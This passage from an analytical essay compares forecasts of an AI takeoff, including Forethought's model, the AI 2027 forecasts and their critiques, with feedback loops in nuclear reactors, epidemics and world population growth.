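2. After each doubling, multiply the doubling time by 2^(q × (1/r − 1)). Here q is the number of times the pace of research doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles. The returns to research, r, already allow for fixed compute. Doublings get faster if r is above 1.
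3. After each doubling, also lower r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling.
4. Count two years of software progress as one year of AI progress, because software supplied only about half of recent progress.

Davidson and Houlden draw four inputs at random from wide ranges. The table lists each input's range and the most progress in any one year when that input is set to its lowest or highest value and the others stay at their medians. The last two columns come from a continuous version of the model and are not the paper's own results.

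| Input | Low | Median | High | Best year, low value | Best year, high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 | 1.3 years of progress | 6.5 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 10.9 |
| Ceiling, in years of ordinary progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| Returns to parallel labour, q | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

With every input at its median, the fastest year contains 4.3 years of ordinary progress. The initial speed-up alone would give four years if the pace then stayed constant.

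In the full simulation, 57 per cent of runs fit at least three years of progress into one year, 18 per cent fit at least ten years into one year, and 12 per cent fit at least ten years into four months. Davidson and Houlden trust these figures to one significant digit at most. They conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as now and might be more than 10 times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major new paradigm.

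The claim about 30 times follows from the ceiling. No run has room for more than 16 years of progress, so none can fit 30 years into any period. The ceiling also rules out ten years of progress in the 40 per cent of runs where it is below ten. Of the other runs, 30 per cent achieve it. If researchers somehow learned that the ceiling was below ten years, the 18 per cent would fall to zero. If they learned that the ceiling was above ten, the figure would rise to about 30 per cent.

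How much the ceiling matters depends on r. With the initial speed-up at 8 and q at 0.3, the best year holds this many years of progress:

| r at the start | Ceiling of 6 years | Ceiling of 11 years | Ceiling of 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 9.4 | 13.4 |
| 3.6 | 6.0 | 10.9 | 15.7 |

At the bottom of the table, software nearly reaches the ceiling within the year, so a more precise value of r would hardly change the result. The ceiling has no effect on the results at the top of the table.

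Better data on r could therefore shrink this forecast's fast end, but only if r turned out to be low. If r were 1.2, even the most favourable values of the other three inputs would give about nine years of progress in a year. If r were 2, Davidson's best guess in 2022, the outcome would depend mostly on the ceiling.

### How much of the fast end is judgement?

The estimate of r starts from one measurement, Epoch's figure of 1.4 for computer vision. Davidson and Houlden double it to count gains in capability as well as efficiency, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after initial training. They lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get bigger hardware to discover new algorithms on. Finally, they subtract 0.5 because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits. The size of that subtraction depends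 on their assumption that software is ten orders of magnitude from those limits, so r also depends on a guess about where the limits are.

Davidson and Houlden had several estimates of the initial speed-up. Two came from a survey of five researchers, whose answers implied a software speed-up of 10 times when they were asked directly and 28 times when they were asked about each source of improvement separately. A simple economic model gave 15 times, and another survey-based calculation gave 21. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems may have already made the easy improvements before full automation.

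The ceiling has the least evidence behind it. Davidson and Houlden assume that training an AI able to automate research takes 10^28 operations, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. AI training would therefore be about four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, and they widen this estimate to between two and six. They list seven ways to do better than human learning, such as more and better-chosen data, algorithms free of the brain's physical constraints, and AI systems that share what they know directly. They give each a rough range, and multiplying these ranges together gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude.

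They thought 14 looked extremely high and suspected that the list counted some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10. Without that adjustment, the most progress any run could contain would be 20 years instead of 16. The largest historical gain they cite is in the efficiency of training GPT-2, which improved by two orders of magnitude over three years.

Changing the model's structure also moves the tail much more than the middle. In one variant, AI speeds up research gradually for five years before reaching its full effect. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17 to 32 per cent, while the chance of three years of progress in one year rises only from 56 to 59 per cent. Because this variant starts earlier, it uses a higher r (with a median of 1.7) and a more distant ceiling.

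Adam Scholl objected that the paper contained far more statistics and formality than such sparse evidence could support. He saw no evidence in the paper about the limits that determine the size of the explosion, and expected casual readers to assume there was some. He particularly disliked that the paper was described as forecasting "exactly how big" the explosion would be.

Davidson agreed to remove the word "exactly" and to add warnings about guesswork, especially about the ceiling. He didn't accept that the paper had no evidence on size. He replied that ten orders of magnitude is a very large gain by the standards of past technology, so r could well fall below 1 before software got that far. He added that the estimated gap between AI and human learning is some evidence about how long the explosion could last. He admitted that he had asked knowledgeable people to guess some of the gains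 beyond human learning, and called those numbers particularly untrustworthy. But he thought dropping the simulation would make the forecast worse, because explicit mathematics lets other people change the assumptions and see the effect.

Scholl has the better case about the top of the range, where the output is little more than the assumed ceiling. Davidson is right about the value of the simulation, because a verbal forecast of "possibly ten times as fast" would depend on the same guess without readers being able to tell.

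### The *AI 2027* takeoff forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland made their forecast in April 2025 to accompany *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. For most of the forecast, they estimate how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, with no extra compute for training, instead of using a general growth equation. A simulation then divides that time by the speed-up from AI, which rises gradually between milestones.

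| Step | Time for people alone (80% range) | Speed-up at the start | Simulated time (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 | 0.3 years (0 to 0.95) |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 | 0.3 years (0.04 to 56) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to general superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 | 0.16 years (0.01 to over 100) |

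If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the median forecast for superintelligence is April 2028, with an 80 per cent range from June 2027 to beyond 2100. That makes the takeoff about 13 months long at the median, three months at the fast end and more than 73 years at the slow end. The long tail is on the slow side, as in other forecasts of how long something will take.

The first step depends on judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be harder for AI. Since that chance is above 10 per cent, the fast end of their forecast (the 10th percentile) has this step taking no time.

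The enormous range for the second step comes from a single guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that people alone would take *h* years to get from an automated average researcher to an automated top one, with a median of 5 and an 80 per cent range from 1 to 25. They assume that ten years of research came before, and that the next step needs twice as many doublings of cumulative research. It then takes

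(10 + h) × ((10 + h)/10)² − (10 + h) years

When *h* is 1, 5 and 25, this gives about 2.3, 19 and 390 years, close to the range in the table. A 25-fold range in the guess for *h* produces a 170-fold range in the result.

The simulation also has no minimum time for training a new AI model, which makes its fast end too fast. At that end, the last two steps take about two weeks and about four days respectively, while training a leading model currently takes about three months. The simulation also leaves out uncertainty about the speed-ups. One of the methods behind the speed-up of 25 has a 90 per cent range of 8 to 139, but the simulation uses only the single value. Leaving out the chance of a larger speed-up makes the fast end too slow, so the net error could go either way.

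Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, and three of them estimated that the second step would take one year, with a range from 0.1 to 2.1 years. Their slow end is far shorter than the simulation's 56 years, and their fast end is more than twice as long as the simulation's. The range narrowed from more than a thousandfold to about twentyfold when different people judged the same question, though nobody had run an experiment between the two estimates.

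The ceiling matters less here than in Forethought's model, because the forecast stops at superintelligence. The scenario shows research speeding up a millionfold by 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they put little effort into that number, and that the story would change little if the speed-up levelled off at a thousandfold.

### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo and Lifland work, replaced that forecast with a single model of both arrival and takeoff. After coding is automated, the central quantity in the model is research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Better taste produces more progress from the same compute.

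The model multiplies taste by the rate at which a company can run experiments, which depends on coding labour and compute. The research equation converts that product into software efficiency, which raises effective compute and so improves taste again. Progress can accelerate through taste alone if taste doubles more than β times for each doubling of effective compute, where β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

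With Lifland's inputs, 38 per cent of simulations meet this condition, and 17 per cent accelerate at least as strongly as the old model did at its median. In the old model, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 30 per cent less time than the last. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20 per cent more time than the last if only taste improves.

Some of this change came from data. The AI Futures Project estimated how fast AI gains research taste from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on a variety of other measures. But those measures are an indirect guide to research taste, and the length of the takeoff is very sensitive to how fast AI gains it. Other inputs are just as uncertain. For example, the 90 per cent range for how much faster research could go with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times.

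The forecasters then adjust the model's results by judgement. Lifland raised the chance that superintelligence follows automated coding within a year from 26 to 30 per cent, and within three years from 43 to 60 per cent. His main reason was that the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo also raised the probability of a fast takeoff. He expected little evidence about takeoff speed over the following year, and thought that disputes about how to model a takeoff mattered more at this stage than evidence about the inputs.

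The model in the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) now simulates the training run needed to put software improvements to use, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised two inputs for research taste after seeing an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research, and this has the opposite effect. His estimate of how fast AI gains taste rose from 2.1 to 2.3, and his estimate of how much better the top human researchers are than the median rose from 3.7 to 4 times.

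Even revisions this small matter, because the median case is close to the threshold. If the old values produced the December result and nothing else changed, Lifland's new values would make each doubling take about 6 per cent longer than the last, instead of 20 per cent. Kokotajlo puts the first input at 3 and the second at about 4, which would make each doubling about 11 per cent shorter than the last. Two colleagues using the same model can therefore disagree about whether the median takeoff accelerates through taste at all.

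Brendan Halstead, who joined them for the 2026 update, adjusts both ends of the range in ways that are reasonable but not based on measurements. In a quarter of his simulations, he sets a minimum takeoff length of six months to allow for bottlenecks the model may have missed. This removes a quarter of the probability the model gave to shorter takeoffs. To allow for faster chip production, he also caps the length at two years in a quarter of simulations, five years in another quarter and ten years in another. These caps halve the chance of a takeoff longer than five years.

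### titotal and the curve that reaches infinity

A computational physicist who writes as titotal criticised a different part of *AI 2027*, its model of when the superhuman coder would arrive. The objection still matters for takeoff forecasts because it concerns growth that becomes infinite at a definite date.

In one version of the model, AI's time horizon (the length of task it can complete) takes 4.5 months to double at first, and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time. The doubling times add up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. titotal pointed out that this date doesn't depend on AI's current horizon or on the horizon a superhuman coder needs. In one test of the simulation, a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes still gave a median arrival date of 2035.

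The date does depend on the 10 per cent figure. If each doubling took 5 per cent less time than the one before, the model would reach infinity after 90 months, and at 15 per cent it would do so after 30. The original model included no uncertainty in this figure, and titotal found no good argument for it.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts that the model had important limitations and a few outright errors. Correcting the problems that titotal and another critic found moved Lifland's median for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The response rejects most of the other criticisms and argues that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. It also argues that the time horizon trend should eventually reach infinity, because AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have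 an infinite time horizon.

That is a fair defence of an infinity at some date, but it doesn't support any particular date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found the same weakness in the replacement model, where changing the input that governs this acceleration could move the predicted automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. According to the note, the time horizon is probably too poorly defined to settle that input's value. It suggests measuring how much AI speeds up work instead.

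The AI Futures Project has since moved in that direction. In 2026 its forecasters gave the most weight to how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2 times and expected automated coding to arrive when it reached about 20 times. Because this target is finite, the forecast date depends much less on whether the trend bends towards infinity.

### Have the ranges narrowed?

Forecast arrival dates have moved a great deal, partly in response to data. When the AI Futures Project put newer figures for compute and algorithmic progress into Davidson's 2023 model, the model's median date for human-level AI moved from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a later 2026 update, extrapolations of time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue gave him nearly the same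 date, and he became slightly more confident.

None of this directly narrows the range of takeoff speeds, and it may raise the fast end. In the AI Futures Model, early arrival and fast takeoff go together because some of the same inputs cause both. Among simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35 per cent accelerate more strongly than the old model's median, compared with 17 per cent of all simulations. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is real. If full automation came later, more compute would have accumulated by then, which could make takeoff faster.

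The closest thing to successive editions of one takeoff forecast is the AI Futures Project's own series:

| Edition | Starting point | Median time to superintelligence | Fast end | Slow end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 model | Superhuman coder | About 1 year | 10% under 3 months | 10% over 73 years |
| December 2025 model, Lifland's inputs | Automated coder | 5 years | 26% under 1 year | 57% over 3 years |
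| The same after Lifland's adjustments | Automated coder | 2 years | 30% under 1 year | 40% over 3 years |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because an automated coder is a somewhat weaker system than a superhuman coder and should arrive earlier. Measured from the superhuman coder, the chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median fell from 50 to 38 per cent. The new model also makes very slow takeoffs less likely, so the distribution narrowed at both ends between April and December. But the AI Futures Project attributes the change at the fast end mainly to its new framework for deciding whether progress accelerates, and the change at the slow end to modelling growth in the supply of compute. In 2026 the training delay lowered the fast end again, while Lifland's new inputs for taste raised it.

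Davidson's estimates form a looser series and have moved back and forth without settling. He put the chance that software progress would accelerate without more hardware at 65 per cent in 2023, about 50 per cent in the March 2025 paper with Hadshar and MacAskill, and about 60 per cent in August 2025. His estimate of the chance that three years of progress would fit into one rose from 50 per cent, in a draft that Kokotajlo and Lifland cite, to about 60 per cent. His best guess for r fell from 2 to 1.2, which lowers the fast end considerably, but the 2025 range of 0.4 to 3.6 still extends well above the old value.

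Forecasts from different groups still differ by about as much as the width of a single group's range. Forethought estimated that its model gave roughly a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the *AI 2027* median. Kokotajlo and Lifland considered that outcome as likely as not.

Expert panels could provide a more independent check. In a pilot study that METR ran in August 2025, experts gave a 20 per cent chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, gave 8 per cent. Forethought's 60 per cent for a similar acceleration is not directly comparable, because it assumes that AI has already automated all AI research, while the panel's figures also depend on whether that happens in time. An expert who accepted the 60 per cent, but gave full automation a one in three chance of arriving in time,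 would also answer 20 per cent.

A single round of answers also can't show whether opinion is converging. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey of experts and superforecasters collected dates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which can't serve as a second round of METR's question. A second round would have to keep the wording fixed, because small changes in wording can change the answers by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites, the median date was 2047 when the question was about machines outperforming people at every task, and 2116 when it was about automating every occupation.

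## How do AI's loops differ from feedback in climate, reactors, epidemics and populations?

Physicists, epidemiologists and demographers have tried to forecast feedback loops close to or above the threshold of 1, with very different results. The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor predicted its critical size before they reached it. Epidemiologists still struggle to predict when a growing outbreak will peak. A 1960 forecast gave a date when world population would become infinite, with a margin of error of only a few years, and that date has now passed.

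### The first reactor

In a reactor, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons that can split other nuclei. The reproduction factor, k, is the number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one, so it corresponds to the loop strength L. Uranium also emits a few neutrons without being struck. While k is below 1, the reactor multiplies these neutrons by 1/(1 − k), the same formula as for the gain. At k = 1 the reaction sustains itself, and engineers call the reactor critical.

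Enrico Fermi's team built Chicago Pile-1 in the autumn of 1942 by stacking layers of graphite bricks, many of them holding lumps of uranium. Each layer raised k, because a larger pile lost a smaller share of its neutrons. Every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it.

The foil counts rose more and more steeply as the pile grew, which made it hard to see where they would become infinite. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, therefore plotted the square of the pile's effective radius divided by the count, which has to reach zero at the critical size. He used the square of the radius because the count grows in proportion to it even without surplus multiplication. The last column below uses his figures to extend a straight line through each row and the one above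 it.

| Layers | Foil count per minute | Radius squared divided by count | Predicted critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 48 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 50 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 | 53 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

The pile became critical at about the 56th layer. With 20 layers still to go, the critical layer could already be predicted from the plot to within about six layers. The error was a safe one, because the predicted layer was too early and the builders would have become careful sooner than necessary.

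Inverse plots can also err in the dangerous direction, by predicting the threshold too late. In a worked example in *Subcritical Multiplication*, from a US Department of Energy training handbook, a reactor becomes critical when the operator has pulled a control rod out by about 13 inches. A line through the readings at 0 and 2 inches puts that point at 22 inches, while a line through the readings at 2 and 4 inches puts it at 13. Power plants still track the inverse count while loading fuel so that operators notice an unexpected approach to the threshold, according to the reference page *1/M Plot*.

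Theory and small-scale tests alone would have done worse. In an account hosted by the Nuclear Museum, Fermi says that thirty piles too small to sustain a reaction came first. He concludes in his report that the tests of the materials had underestimated the reproduction factor, k, by about 0.003 or 0.004. According to the United States Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history of the bomb project, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. The finished pile had a k of only 1.0006, so with an error of 0.003, the builders couldn't have known from the tests which side of the threshold they were on.

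### Why the inverse tames the tail

By Roe and Baker's rule of thumb for the climate, the error in the gain is roughly the error in the feedback times the square of the gain. Fermi used the same relation in reverse. He measured the gain and calculated k from it, so the error in k was roughly the error in the gain divided by the square of the gain. At a gain of 100, a 5 per cent error in the count is an error of 5 in the gain but only 0.0005 in k. His estimate of the remaining distance to the threshold therefore became more precise as the pile approached it.

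This works only if the count settles after each change, and near the threshold it settles slowly. Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test* describes how the team pulled out the last rod in steps on 2 December 1942. At one step, Fermi pointed to where the trace on the graph would level off. It leveled off there within a few minutes, and the team waited another seven minutes before moving the rod again.

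An AI laboratory could draw a similar plot. In steady growth, 1 − L equals the growth rate of efficiency without feedback divided by the growth rate with it, so the laboratory could calculate this ratio for each model generation and extrapolate the trend. But AI progress takes years to settle into steady growth. If outside inputs triple each year and a loop with L at exactly 1 switches on, growth is three times as fast after a year, and the plot would show L as 0.67 instead of 1. By then newer models would probably have changed L again. The laboratory would also have to judge how fast it would have progressed without AI, whereas Fermi had a formula for his baseline.

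### Delayed neutrons

With all the neutron absorbers removed, each generation of neutrons in the pile was 0.06 per cent larger than the last, and the power doubled about once a minute. If fission released every neutron immediately, the power would have doubled about every second, because a generation lasts roughly a thousandth of a second in graphite. But fission fragments release about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons seconds or even a minute later. As long as the growth per generation is smaller than that share, the reaction can't grow without the late neutrons, so their delay limits how fast it grows.

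The delay gave people time to act. With one of the rods a centimetre from its critical position, the intensity took about four hours to double. Fermi's team could hold the pile steady by moving a rod a centimetre or two now and then, and any one of the cadmium strips could stop the reaction. But once k passes about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons sustain the reaction by themselves, and the power can double in a fraction of a second.

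AI's loops could behave the same way. In the earlier example of a weak software loop joined to a slow compute loop, gains took 6.6 years to double. If the software loop strengthened from 0.5 to 1.1, gains would double in less than nine months. The slow compute loop restrains the software loop only while the software loop's strength is below 1. AI research could also shorten AI's own delays, whereas physics fixes the share of delayed neutrons in a reactor.

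### Epidemics: the loop is measurable, the peak isn't

Epidemiologists measure loop strength with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. When R is below 1, an outbreak that begins with one case grows to 1/(1 − R) cases on average.

The average can be a poor guide to any single outbreak. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* (Drake, 2005) analysed a model in which people infect others and recover at random, and assumed that the forecaster knows both rates exactly. The standard deviation of the outbreak's size still exceeds its mean whenever R is above about 0.41. At an R of 0.9, the model's formulas give a mean of 10 cases and a standard deviation of 41, and more than half of outbreaks end with the first case.

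This kind of chance probably affects AI progress less, because that progress is the sum of many separate improvements. Similarly, the size of an outbreak that starts from 100 independent cases varies only a tenth as much, relative to its average, as the size of one that starts from a single case. Chance would matter more if an acceleration in AI depended on a few rare discoveries.

When R is above 1, the practical question is when the outbreak will peak. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied this with Spain's first wave of COVID-19. In their model, people enter lockdown at a daily rate q and leave it at a rate p, because they have essential jobs or stop complying. The reproduction number then falls from its initial value towards

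R × p / (p + q)

The epidemic shrinks if this final value is below 1, but if it is above 1, cases settle into slower exponential growth until the virus runs out of people to infect. The growth rate falls in both cases, so a visible slowdown doesn't show that a peak is coming.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to data up to 29 March 2020. It fit past cases well, but only 26 per cent of the parameter values compatible with the data led to a peak through lockdown. The 95 per cent range for future cases included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. Spain's cases peaked around 18 April. That doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because events with a 26 per cent chance happen fairly often, and the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended.

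Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues used their own equations to generate an artificial epidemic in which the lockdown fails, with no noise or missing cases. Data from the growing phase still left a 3 per cent chance that the lockdown would succeed.

Their formula shows how hard it is to tell from early data whether an epidemic will grow or die out. In the artificial epidemic, 0.7 per cent of confined people leave lockdown each day, and cases eventually double about once a month. If only 0.3 per cent left each day, the epidemic would die out. Yet 18 days into the lockdown, the two case counts would differ by only 6 per cent, and after 60 days by a factor of two.

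Studies of other outbreaks mostly agree. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* found that the turning points of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto could be identified 5 to 10 days after they happened. For Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the final size converged only once the data ran slightly past the turning point. At least one forecast did succeed in advance. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* reports that a forecast completed on 10 April 2022 correctly placed the turning point on 13 April. But forecasting three days ahead under an exceptionally strict lockdown is much easier than forecasting months ahead.

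AI forecasters face a similar difficulty, because present growth is weak evidence of how the loop will respond to a change that has only just begun. But epidemiologists have the great advantage of knowing the ceiling on total infections. In the standard model without intervention, about 80 per cent of the population is infected at an R of 2, 94 per cent at an R of 3, and nearly everyone at an R of 6. Doubling a high R can therefore hardly change the final total, though it greatly changes the timing.

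### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

The clearest warning about extrapolating a loop comes from three engineers at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They knew that biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population down, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. But people communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might be better at keeping its members alive. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

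growth rate of N = a × N^(1/k)

This is the accelerating growth law from earlier, with 1/k in place of the exponent p. Its solution is a hyperbola, and the best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent k came out at 0.990 ± 0.009, and the typical deviation from the data was 7 per cent. At t = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the equation divides by zero and the population becomes infinite. The error on that date was ± 5.5 years.

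They meant the infinity as a warning. According to Time, which covered the paper in 1960, von Foerster didn't really believe it would happen. The date has now passed, and world population is a little over 8 billion.

The equation was fairly accurate for a while. For 1994 it gives 5.6 billion people, and Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the actual population was slightly higher. For 2020 it gives 27 billion, more than three times the actual number.

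The break showed up much sooner in growth rates. World population grew by about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, somewhat faster than the equation predicted, and then slowed. By 1994 the equation predicted growth of 3 per cent a year, but actual growth was about 1.5 per cent. The lead built up in the 1960s kept the slowdown from showing in the total for decades. An analyst watching for a change in AI's loop should likewise follow the rate of progress as well as the level of capability.

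Growth slowed because births fell. Until then, more people had produced more inventions, which supported more people, and better living conditions had let more children survive. As countries grew richer, with better schooling and contraception, parents had fewer children, so further inventions no longer produced proportionally more inventors. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that this broken link cancelled the singularity. Machines partly made up for the missing people, but they couldn't do research. AI could restore the loop by letting money buy researchers. If he is right, the population record is a reason to take an AI takeoff seriously, but it also shows that one changed link can stop an acceleration that had lasted two thousand years.

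The error bar on the 1960 date did not account for this possibility. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, Napoleon to within 30, and they themselves to within about 10. Most of this improvement came from being closer to the date, since the errors were about a quarter of the time remaining for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about a seventh for Napoleon and the 1960 estimate. None of the data could show whether births would keep responding to prosperity in the same way, because that response had never changed much before.

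The equation also fails when run backwards, putting the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* (rf.mokslasplius.lt) adds a limit to growth and fits the newer data reasonably well, but that fit uses data from after the slowdown. The data up to 1958 followed the hyperbola closely and gave no sign of where the limit lay.

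### The five systems compared

| | Climate | Reactor | Epidemic | World population | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What feeds back | Warming, through vapour, ice and clouds | Neutrons | Infections | People and their inventions | Research ability, and money for compute |
| Is loop strength stable? | Roughly, for moderate warming | Yes, unless operators or heat change it | No, it falls as people become immune or cautious | It seemed so until the 1960s | No, it rises with automation and may later fall |
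| Can people rerun it or approach it slowly? | No | Yes, both | No, but there are many past outbreaks | No | In part, through experiments and pauses |
| What physics or independent record bounds it? | Energy balance and past climates | Neutron physics and tests on small piles | The number of people who can catch it | Human biology, food and land | Chips and electricity for now, but no known software limit |
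| What ends the growth? | A warmer planet radiates more heat | Control rods, or the reactor's own heat | Immunity or fewer contacts | Fewer births | Unknown: harder ideas, scarce compute, a ceiling or a decision to stop |
| Do people respond to the forecast? | Yes, over decades | Yes, within seconds or minutes | Yes, within days or weeks | Mostly for other reasons | Yes, by investing more or by slowing down |

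The climate loop is the simplest to think about, because L is below 1 and people's reactions to a forecast don't change it. Cutting emissions reduces warming but doesn't change the climate's sensitivity. In the other loops, L can rise above 1, and people's control over the system matters as much as the data.

### Does AI's changing loop make the tail wider?

Loop strength changes in other systems too. Fermi changed k with every layer he added to the pile, but he could still forecast the critical point because each change was small and the pile responded quickly compared with the pace of building. AI developers release new models before the previous ones have had their full effect on research, so the loop's strength changes again before the last change can be fully measured.

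An epidemic weakens its own loop, since each person who recovers with immunity is one fewer to infect, whereas AI progress strengthens its loop at first. Harder ideas or scarce compute may weaken the AI loop later. Because the sizes of these opposing effects are unknown, forecasters can't rule out a strong loop in the middle period, even with good measurements from the start. That is a sound reason to give AI forecasts a wider upper tail than epidemic forecasts.

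The unknown ceiling is an even stronger reason. The population forecast shows how much an independent limit can help. National populations have rarely grown by more than about 4 per cent a year from births alone, and anyone in 1960 could have used that as a rough maximum for the world. The equation's growth rate passes 4 per cent in 2002. Holding growth at 4 per cent from then on gives a population of about 20 billion in November 2026, instead of infinity. That is more than twice the true figure, but it is a usable upper bound, and it didn't require anyone to foresee the fall in births.

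The nearest equivalent in AI is a minimum feedback delay, which would also remove the infinity from the model. But unlike human gestation, which takes nine months however many people there are, a training run's length depends on hardware, algorithms and the developers' choices. Until someone finds a limit that better AI can't move, uncertainty about the ceiling will keep the fast end of the forecast range wide.

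### Does control over AI development make the tail narrower?

AI developers can log every experiment, vary the number of AI researchers and stop work altogether, while climate scientists can do nothing comparable. In principle, this makes AI's feedback loop more like a reactor's than the climate's.

A laboratory copying Fermi's approach would automate a few more research tasks, then wait for the pace of progress to settle before automating more. It would also test the loop on small models before larger ones. But Fermi's small piles were informative because neutrons behave the same way in small and large blocks of graphite, and even so the error was several times the final margin. Some AI methods work much better at large scale, so small tests would be less informative.

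Waiting to measure each step would also slow developers down. If most of a step's effect took a year to appear, five steps would take five years, and a laboratory that waited alone would fall behind its rivals. The ability to pause therefore narrows the forecast only if developers use it to take measurements. Data collected while everyone keeps accelerating has much the same weakness as Spain's case counts in March 2020.

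Forecasting is even harder when people respond to the forecast, because their response changes the outcome and makes past forecasts hard to judge. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, Drake notes, the average time from first symptoms to isolation in hospital fell from about six days to two within a month. A forecast made in the first week would have looked too pessimistic because faster isolation slowed the spread. In AI, a prediction of fast takeoff could lead governments to slow development, or persuade investors to pay for more chips. It is therefore uncertain whether the response would slow takeoff or speed it up, whereas the direction of the response is rarely in doubt in an epidemic.

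### Several laboratories in one loop

Controlling one laboratory's loop may not be enough to prevent a sustained acceleration. Two lumps of uranium, each too small to sustain a reaction alone, can sustain one when brought together, because neutrons escaping from one enter the other. In Burtsev's model, laboratories whose own loops would fade can sustain an acceleration together in the same way.

He describes the links between laboratories in a table with a row and a column for each laboratory. The diagonal entries are the laboratories' own reproduction numbers. Each other entry measures how much an improvement at one laboratory increases later research at another, through published papers, shared software, former employees or access to the same models. As with the feedback matrix for software and compute, improvements grow if the table's dominant eigenvalue is above 1. Epidemiologists use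 the same calculation for a disease that spreads between towns.

Exchange between laboratories strengthens their joint loop only if improvements flow in both directions. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own and each gains 0.35 from the other, the joint number is 1.05. If instead the first gains 0.1 from the second and the second gains 0.6 from the first, the total exchange is the same but the joint number is only 0.94. If others copy a leading laboratory but it learns nothing from them, the copying does not raise the joint number at all.

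Burtsev runs three illustrative scenarios with the same ceiling and thresholds as his weakly self-sustaining case, in which a single laboratory took 12.9 years to reach AGI and another 11.8 to reach ASI.

| Scenario | Research effort | Feedback delay | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories that share little | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange, each laboratory below 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
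| Rival blocs, each below 1, with uneven exchange | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 9.0 | 4.4 |

In Burtsev's model, the open laboratories put in the least effort and still have the shortest interval between AGI and ASI, because their improvements reinforce one another. Burtsev chose the strength of this exchange between laboratories, so the results are only an example of what is possible. Nobody has measured how much leading laboratories gain from each other's work, and these laboratories have become more secretive about their methods.

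In a joint loop, a pause at one laboratory could have a larger effect than that laboratory's size suggests. In the earlier example of three laboratories with a joint number of 1.1, removing one would leave the other two at 0.85, too low to sustain an acceleration, provided that they no longer learned from it. If the other laboratories could sustain the acceleration on their own, the pause would only slow it.

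### The argument that most loops fizzle

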